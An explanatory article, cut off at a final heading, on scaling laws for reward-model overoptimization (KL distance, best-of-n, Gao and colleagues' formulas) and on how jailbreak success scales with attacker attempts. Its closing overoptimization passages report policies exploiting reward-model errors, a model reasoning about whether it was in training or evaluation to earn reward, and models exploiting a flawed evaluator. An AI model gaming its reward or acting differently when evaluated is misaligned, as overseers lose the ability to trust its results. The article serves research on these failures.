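# Scaling laws for reward-model overoptimization and jailbreak budgets

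## What is being optimized, and how is the effort measured?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a short formula that relates a system's performance to the amount of some input, such as data, computing power or attempts. The best-known scaling laws concern capability, but two groups bear on safety. One describes how a language model's answers change as developers optimize them harder against an imperfect measure of quality. Past some point the answers get worse while the measure keeps improving, which researchers call overoptimization. The other concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. These laws relate the success of jailbreaks to the number of attempts an attacker makes or the number of examples the attacker puts in the prompt.

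### Reward models and what they stand in for

Developers commonly turn a raw language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model is usually also a language model, with its output layer changed to return a single number, the score, for each answer. In the standard recipe, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

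Once trained, the reward model replaces the human raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This loop can run over far more answers than anyone could pay people to read.

The reward model's score is an imperfect proxy for what people want. For example, if people preferred the longer answer in most comparisons because it was more thorough, the reward model may have learned to reward length. This does little harm as long as the answers being scored resemble those in the comparisons. But optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them, and a more extensive search can find more overrated ones.

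Reward-model overoptimization is usually described as an example of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage has no numbers, so a developer who accepts it still doesn't know whether the measure becomes unreliable after ten candidate answers or ten thousand.

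Measuring overoptimization requires two scores. The proxy reward is the score being optimized, and the gold reward is the score treated as the truth. Human judgments would be the natural gold reward, but fitting a curve takes a great many of them and they are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model instead. In their experiments, the gold reward first rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases.

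### How far a model has moved

The horizontal axis of such a curve needs a unit of optimization. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the optimized model and the initial one. Write p(y) for the initial model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) for the optimized model's. Then

D = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the logarithm is the natural one, which makes the unit the nat.

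Take a model with only two possible answers, A and B, which it gives equally often. After training it gives A 90% of the time. Then D = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. If training goes on until the model always gives A, D reaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, and can go no higher in that direction. Had A been a one-in-a-thousand answer at the start, the same end point would have cost log 1,000, about 6.9 nats. So D is large when a model has come to favor things it used to say rarely. ("Distance" is a loose word here. Moving from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives 0.51 nats, not 0.37.)

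For small shifts, D grows with the square of the shift. Moving A from 50% to 55% gives a D of about 0.005 nats, and moving it from 50% to 60% gives about 0.020, four times as much for twice the shift. Gao and colleagues therefore write their formulas in terms of d = √D, which roughly doubles when the shift doubles.

For reinforcement learning, researchers have to estimate D from the trained model's outputs. There is a simpler way to optimize, best-of-n sampling, for which a formula gives D at once. The model draws n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Nobody changes any weights, yet the answers that come out follow a different distribution from the initial model's, with

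D = log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula for D comes from ranking the possible answers by proxy reward. Each answer has a percentile u between 0 and 1, and a single draw is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n draws falls at u with density n·u^(n−1), so selection multiplies the chance of an answer at percentile u by that factor. D is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers, which is log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so D = log n − (n−1)/n.

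| n | D (nats) | d = √D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Distance gets expensive quickly. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 multiplies the computing bill by sixty and adds about four nats.

The formula is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same expression as a bound. In the two-answer model, if the reward model prefers A, the best of ten draws is A unless all ten are B, so D is just under log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40, and it keeps growing with n while the true value stays below log 2. The ranking argument relies on a continuous range of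 percentiles, but a model with two answers has only two steps.

Beirami and colleagues also show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ. At n = 60,000, this guarantees a negligible error only if δ is well below one in a billion. A reply of a hundred words, each with even odds given the words before it, has a probability of about 10^−30. The formula should therefore usually be safe to use for paragraphs of prose, but it is badly off for yes-or-no questions.

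KL distance, D, works well for comparing amounts of optimization within one method, but the same D represents different amounts of optimization in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n to get the same effect. D grows roughly with log n for best-of-n, and roughly with the square of the number of training steps for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to reward, which raises D without changing the proxy or gold reward.

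### Counting an attacker's effort

Jailbreak studies mostly measure effort by counting attempts. The attempt budget, N, is the number of independent tries an attacker gets at each harmful request. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which at least one try gets a harmful answer. Suppose a test set has 200 harmful requests. If 20 of them get a harmful answer on the first try, the ASR at N = 1 is 10%. If 158 get one within 100 tries, the ASR at N = 100 is 79%. An ASR means little without its budget. It also depends on which requests are in the set and on the person or software that judges whether an answer is harmful.

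The number of shots, s, measures a different kind of effort. A shot is an example question with its answer, which the attacker places in the prompt before the final question. A prompt containing a hundred shots produces only one answer, whereas each attempt produces its own.

An attack success rate (ASR) cannot exceed 100%, so its curve flattens as it approaches that limit. Researchers often get a simpler shape by plotting −log p, where p is the probability of success. This value is 4.6 when p is 1%, 2.3 at 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%, and it falls toward zero as success becomes certain.

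The simpler shape is often a power law, a relation of the form y = a·x^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − b·log x, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b is the steepness of the line, and a is the value of y at x = 1. The made-up figures above fit a power law with a = 2.3 and b = 0.5. With these values, −log ASR is 2.3 at one attempt (10% success) and 0.23 at a hundred (79%), and it would be 0.023 at ten thousand (about 98%).

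People easily confuse power laws with exponential decay, in which each further unit of effort removes the same fraction of what is left. An attack that broke 12% of the surviving requests at every new try would leave survivors that shrink exponentially. Here are two curves that agree at one attempt and again at ten:

| Attempts | Power law (b = 0.5) | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
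| 10 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.000003 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | about 3 × 10^−56 |

Under the power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the quantity by 3.16. Under exponential decay, every nine additional attempts divide it by 3.16. Measurements at only one and ten attempts therefore can't distinguish the two curves, which differ by a factor of more than 30,000 at a hundred attempts. A straight line on logarithmic axes is decent evidence for a power law if it spans several factors of ten, but weak evidence if it spans only one.

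The two constants also matter for defense. Suppose y is −log ASR, which a defender wants to keep high, and b is 0.5. A defense that doubles the intercept a forces the attacker to make four times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. A defense that halves the exponent b helps more as the attacker's budget grows. With a = 1, getting y down to 0.1 would take 10,000 attempts instead of 100, and getting it down to 0.01 would take 100 million instead of 10,000.

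### Effort against one target, and change between generations

In everything discussed so far, the target is a single model or reward model that stays fixed while somebody draws more samples, trains for longer or makes more attempts. Many of the best-known graphs in AI instead show release date on the horizontal axis, with each point representing a new model. The two kinds of graph can look similar, but a smooth line on one is no evidence for a smooth line on the other.

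The time horizons published by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, are a good example of a regular trend across generations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success against the human time, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, in human hours, rather than how long the agent works, which is usually much less.

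Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed harder tasks because its older set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours, as it had warned in May.

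This trend is exponential growth in calendar time, so it makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

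METR's data also show why more effort and a newer model are not interchangeable. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More tries would help with the mixed third but would probably do little, at least in modest numbers, for the tasks it always failed. A better model would help with those.

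The laws of overoptimization and jailbreak budgets are almost entirely about how results change with effort. An experimenter holds the target fixed, increases n, D, N or s, and records the result. Anyone with access to the same models can repeat the experiment. Some studies also refit the curve for models of several sizes to see how its constants change, as Gao and colleagues did with reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Without that step, a curve measured on one model is a poor predictor of the curve for its successor, whose intercept and exponent may both differ.

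## How does true reward change as a model is optimized against a proxy?

Researchers knew that heavy optimization could worsen a model's answers before anyone fitted a curve to the decline. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, optimized them to different degrees against the same reward model, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* (April 2022) reports that reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats of KL distance before the true reward began to fall.

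These reports located a turning point but gave no formula for it. Gao and colleagues could fit one because their gold reward came from a reward model instead of people.

### A reward model in place of people

The experiments use the same setting as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The prompts are written instructions for a broad range of language tasks. The gold reward model, which stands in for true reward, has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had already trained it on human comparisons and used it as a proxy for human preferences when building InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI chose this size over 175 billion because the larger reward models trained less stably and needed far more computing power.

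Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written answers. A model then wrote two answers to the same prompt, the gold reward model scored both, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons, set aside 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model, called the policy, against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

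They optimized either with best-of-n sampling or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in many small steps. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the initial model in all but one set of experiments.

Measuring best-of-n directly takes n answers per trial, which requires a lot of computation when n is large. Gao and colleagues instead drew a single batch of m answers and ranked them from worst to best by proxy reward. The answer in position i is the best of a random group of n from the batch with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging the gold scores with these weights estimates the best-of-n gold score for every n up to m.

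They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

### Two formulas and their peaks

For best-of-n, the average gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d).

Here d is √D, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold reward rises with d, and β controls how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. In terms of D, the formula is α√D − βD, a gain proportional to the square root of the distance minus a loss proportional to the distance. The use of d follows *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which researchers at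 Anthropic found that reward rose roughly linearly with √D during training.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
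| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/4β | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| d where the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score. That expression is the position of the peak, and its height is α²/4β.)

The last row gives the point at which true reward has fallen back to its starting value. This happens at twice the peak's d (four times its D) for best-of-n, and at e times the peak's d (about 7.4 times its D) for reinforcement learning.

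With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the experiments), true reward under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats. Best-of-n reaches 4 nats when n is just under 148.

| n | D (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

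Most of the benefit comes from the first ten draws. The curve is also very flat near its peak, so a developer who drew 1,000 answers instead of 148 would lose about 5% of the gain and spend nearly seven times as much on computing. The answers would become worse than they started only beyond 16 nats, or around 24 million draws, so with these numbers overoptimization by best-of-n mostly wastes money.

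Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n can, and its peak is more sensitive to the constants because it depends exponentially on their ratio. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves it to about 20 nats, whereas the same proportional cut in the best-of-n example moves the peak only from 4 nats to 6.25. A small error in estimating β for a reinforcement learning run can therefore cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

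### How well the formulas predicted new data

A curve with two adjustable constants can easily fit a simple rise and fall, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula. A better test is whether the formula predicts data collected after it was chosen. Gao and colleagues did this for best-of-n. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the gold rewards followed the prediction.

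This extrapolation covered a sixtyfold increase in compute, but only about a 30% increase in d, the variable the formula uses, from 2.43 to 3.16. It was a real test, but over a fairly modest stretch of the curve. The decline should still show in that range, because the gold reward in the illustrative table falls by almost a third between those two points.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues state in the published version of their paper that they chose it after seeing all the data. They then fitted the constants to the early part of each run and checked the fit against the later part. This tests whether the constants are stable, but they had already chosen the formula's shape to suit the whole run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later provided some independent support by fitting the same formula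 to methods that train no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### What changes the constants

α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. Gao and colleagues varied only the proxy's size, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, both constants changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, and only β changed. Because β falls as the reward model grows, a larger reward model allows more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall. This smooth scaling is probably the most useful finding for a developer, who could in principle fit the constants on a few small reward models and predict the peak for a bigger one.

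The linear fall in β with the logarithm of size probably can't continue indefinitely, because β would reach zero at some finite size and overoptimization would disappear. The design also makes the larger proxies look better than they are. They have the same architecture as the gold reward model, and the biggest has half as many parameters, so it may share some of the gold model's mistakes. According to the published version, the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

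More training data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing, which gives a test loss of log 2, or about 0.693. The loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, so the reward model needed more distinct comparisons rather than more training steps. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues note that this result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their setup.

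Above the threshold, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but α and β did not follow a clean formula. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since given a formula for the peak gold reward, which grew with √(log M) in their experiments, where M is the number of comparisons. With their smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well. Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak only modestly.

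A reward model can be improved by making it larger or by training it on more data. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss. Their results weakly supported this. If this is right, a developer could estimate a reward model's robustness from its test loss, which is already measured during training.

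Policy size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same D, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This mildly eases the worry that more capable policies will exploit a given reward model's errors sooner, but the evidence comes from only two policies, which differ in size by a factor of five and are both tiny by 2026 standards.

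### Why a nat of one method is not a nat of the other

Reinforcement learning needs more KL distance than best-of-n for the same effect or, as OpenAI wrote in the earlier blog post, "not all nats are equal." This is because the two methods change different things.

Best-of-n changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's rank under the proxy. Two answers with nearly the same score keep nearly the same relative odds, so almost none of the distance from the original model comes from changes that don't affect the proxy score. The ideal policy, which gets the highest possible proxy reward for a given D, works similarly. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, for a simplified language model, best-of-n comes close to this ideal when answers are long.

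Reinforcement learning changes weights that all answers share, so training toward higher-scoring answers can also alter phrasing, tone and other things that don't affect the score. Each of these changes adds to D, which can therefore be large even when little of importance has changed. If a policy came to open every reply with a phrase it used to produce once in a thousand replies, that alone would add 6.9 nats to D, even if the replies were otherwise as good as before. D can also stay small when something important changes. If a policy changed its behavior completely on one prompt in a thousand, adding 7 nats on that prompt, the average D would rise by only 0.007 nats.

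A developer who finds that true reward peaks at a KL distance of 10 nats under reinforcement learning therefore can't be sure where it will peak under best-of-n with the same reward model. Gao and colleagues said on the forum LessWrong that they used KL distance mostly because earlier work had.

Proxy reward is a better common scale for comparing the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward, so its inefficiency in nats does not make it the worse method.

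### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers commonly guard against overoptimization with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the initial model. During training, they subtract more from an answer's reward the more probable that answer has become relative to the initial model.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths and plotted gold reward against D. All the runs lay on the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on it. At a given D, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, so the gap between them grew. They therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

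They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and it is one of the less secure findings in the paper. PPO already limits how far the policy can move from its own recent versions, which indirectly slows the growth of D. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Other work also conflicts with their result. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a penalty worked better when the current policy periodically replaced the initial model as its reference point than when the penalty was fixed or weakened over time.

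### What retraining the reward model should buy

Another common defense is to pause training, collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers, train a new reward model on them, and resume. The reinforcement learning formula can be used to estimate how much this helps.

Split a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round covers d/k, so by the formula it adds

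(d/k)(α − β log(d/k))

to the gold reward. Adding up k such rounds cancels the division by k outside the parentheses, and log(d/k) is log d − log k. The total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Over the same total distance d, k rounds give βd log k more gold reward than a single round. In the illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round that stops where the gold reward peaks, at d = 2.72, gives a reward of 1.36. Two rounds covering the same distance would give 2.30.

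Gao and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the constants α and β stay the same in every round, which means that each new reward model is as good on the new answers as the first one was on the old. The second is that distances add up in d rather than D. This has some support, since D grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to them. Under the second assumption, two rounds of 4 nats each (d = 2) take the policy 16 nats (d = 4) from where it began.

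The formula puts the peak at d = k·exp(α/β − 1), where the improvement is k times the peak improvement from a single round, so a hundred rounds would give a hundred times the improvement. The researchers say that this can hold only up to some maximum k, because the underlying law must fail when the distance per round gets very small.

Experiments suggest that the limit comes early. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds and found that retraining helped a great deal, but the gains flattened after about three. The policy did best when every round started again from the initial model with all the comparisons collected so far, and worst when it continued from the latest policy, as the formula assumes. This wasn't a clean test of the formula, because the early rounds ran well past their peaks and the policy then had to recover. But it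 does show that a developer who overshoots in the first round can't count on the second to repair the damage.

### Where the formulas fail

The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. It is almost linear in d, but for best-of-n it curves slightly, and a straight-line fit predicted poorly. When Gao and colleagues fitted their two formulas to the early proxy scores, the predictions for larger distances were too low. This is a practical problem because developers can observe the proxy reward during real training, but not the more predictable gold reward.

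The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right for very small distances, because its slope, α − β log d − β, grows without limit as d approaches zero, where training starts. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so the formula also gives R = α whatever β is. Since α was the same for every reward model, the formula predicts the same gold reward for all of them at 1 nat. Below 1 nat, it even predicts higher gold reward for the worse reward models than for the better ones.

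Gao and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a sensible slope at the start but predicted the later part of the runs substantially worse. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), where γ is a third constant. With γ = 1, this is the best-of-n formula. The best fits for reinforcement learning had a small γ, and as γ approaches zero, the expression approaches the logarithmic formula once α and β are adjusted to match. The two laws therefore belong to one family, in which the loss sets in more gradually for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues kept the logarithm because it fitted well with one fewer constant.

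The analysis also excludes two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which predicted preferences little better than chance and did not fit the trend. Excluding them is defensible, since a reward model that has learned almost nothing hardly serves as a proxy. But it means the smooth trend with size begins only above some minimum size, much as more data helps only above 2,000 comparisons.

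Even where the formulas work, they describe averages over many prompts. A single prompt can look very different. The paper includes the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage on mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
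| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward climbs steadily while the gold reward jumps up and down. The gold reward model also makes errors, such as rating the wrong answer, "pothole", above the right one, "sponge". An optimizer that found these errors would raise the gold reward without giving people answers they like better. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Their experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it was trained on, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. They also worked almost entirely in the InstructGPT setting, though they mention visually similar curves in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser.

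The researchers' most serious warning is about policies that manipulate the proxy on purpose. The policies in these experiments came to exploit the reward model's errors because training rewarded whatever scored well, and the researchers judged them too weak to plan it. A more capable policy might work out how its answers are scored and target the weak spots. The researchers write that the laws may then break down, possibly suddenly rather than gradually, and they advise caution about extrapolating.

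Researchers have since observed parts of this behavior. By the end of one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI researchers saw a model reason elaborately about whether it was in training or evaluation and which behavior would earn reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to exploit a flawed evaluator. The exploitation became visible only once direct probes could also detect that a model had learned how the evaluator judged its work.

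## Why does the gain follow the square root of KL distance, and why does it reverse?

In the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted, the gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL distance. A short proof explains this rise. If the rewards of the initial model's answers follow a bell curve, no optimization method can raise the average reward faster than in proportion to d, and good methods come close to that limit. The proof does not explain the later fall, which is harder to account for.

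### A ceiling on any reward

Suppose the rewards of the initial model's answers have a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As before, p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the initial and the optimized model give answer y. The proof starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any function f of the answers:

average of f under q ≤ D + log(average of e^f under p).

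Moving D to the left side shows why. D is the average of log(q/p) under q, so the left side becomes the average of log(e^f · p/q) under q. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of e^f · p/q under q is the average of e^f under p.

Now let f(y) = t(r(y) − μ), where r(y) is the reward of answer y and t is any positive number. The average of f under q is tG, where G is the gain in average reward. For a Gaussian, the average of e^f under p is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

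tG ≤ D + t²σ²/2, or G ≤ D/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that makes the right side smallest. That is t = √(2D)/σ, which gives

G ≤ σ√(2D).

The mean reward can therefore rise by at most 2 standard deviations at a KL distance of 2 nats, and by at most 4 at 8 nats. An optimizer reaches this limit exactly when it shifts the whole bell curve upward without changing its width. A shift of δ produces a KL distance of δ²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward.

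*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves the result for all rewards whose tails are no fatter than a Gaussian's, not just Gaussian ones, with σ now a constant that describes the tails. No algorithm can exceed the ceiling, and only fatter tails can raise it. If rewards always lie between −B and B, the ceiling is B√(2D).

For best-of-n, there is a direct check. If the reward is Gaussian and the user picks the answer with the highest reward, the gain is the expected maximum of n Gaussian draws, which grows like σ√(2 log n). With σ = 1:

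| n | D (nats) | Expected maximum | Ceiling √(2D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 |

Best-of-n achieves between 91% and 95% of the largest gain any method could achieve at the same KL distance. The square root therefore comes from the rarity of high rewards under a bell curve and has little to do with language models specifically.

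The pattern changes when the reward jumps from one answer to the next instead of varying smoothly. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with 200 possible answers in which the best has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the second best 1 in 1,000 and the third best 1 in 10. D levels off, then climbs again when n is large enough to find the next better answer, at around 1,000 draws and again at around 100,000. The reward would also climb in steps.

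The ceiling applies to the gold reward as well as to the proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that gains in gold reward cannot grow faster than √D, and derives a further bound for selection with an imperfect proxy. Optimizing against the proxy alone will usually leave the gold reward well below the ceiling.

### A second ceiling set by the training data

The limit σ√(2D) does not depend on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues derived a second limit that depends on M, the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data.

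They treat alignment as selection from a large pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. For each prompt, a random fraction ρ of the pool is relevant. The initial model picks among the relevant answers independently of their rewards, so its average reward is the Gaussian's mean, μ. The optimized model receives M comparisons before it picks, and it must stay within a distance D of the initial model.

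M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Only a fraction ρ of those are relevant to a given prompt, so the data carries information about roughly 2ρM candidates. Any other answer is worth μ on average. The model can therefore do no better than to find the best of about 2ρM Gaussian draws, or to settle for μ if they are all worse. An argument much like the first one limits that gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2ρM)). Since both limits apply at once,

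G ≤ σ√(2 · min(D, log(1 + 2ρM))).

The ceiling rises with √D until D reaches log(1 + 2ρM), then stays flat. With M = 300,000 comparisons and ρ = 1% (a value chosen for illustration), it stops rising at 8.7 nats, at a gain of 4.2 standard deviations. With ten times as many comparisons, it would stop rising at 11 nats, at a gain of 4.7 standard deviations.

The gain can also come close to this ceiling. Suppose the developers fix a set of about √(2M) answers and compare every pair in it. This ranks the whole set, and the model can then pick the highest-ranked relevant answer that its distance budget allows. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2 once D and the amount of data are large. Random errors in the comparisons don't change the ceiling, but the model may need more data to approach it.

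This suggests that D should grow like log(ρM) as the developer optimizes. If D grows more slowly, the developer wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and if it grows faster, they risk overoptimization. For best-of-n, where D grows like log n, the number of draws should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer can't use this rule to calculate exactly where to stop, because ρ is a stylized quantity that they can't measure from a real dataset.

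Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions people had asked chatbots, and had a small language model write 600 answers to each. The gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of these answers. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

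For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak (measured by R²), compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% across all three proxies, and still about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. Results were nearly the same when they replaced best-of-n with a method that reweights the sampled answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning.

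These fits are good, but they are a weaker test of the theory than their percentages make them look. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range √(log M) is almost a straight-line function of log M, so log M itself fitted the smallest proxy nearly as well, although √(log M) did significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. Finally, the fits are to the height of the peak, so the advice about D, which concerns the peak's position, rests on the theory rather than on these fits.

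The theory also differs from the experiment in that a comparison gives the reward model information only about the two answers in it. In the experiment, every test prompt and answer was new, so all the gain came from the reward model's ability to generalize, which ρ represents only crudely. The gold rewards weren't quite Gaussian either. In the four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The square-root-logarithm pattern seems to hold despite these differences, but the experiment doesn't confirm the theory's explanation for it.

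### Why neither ceiling produces a fall

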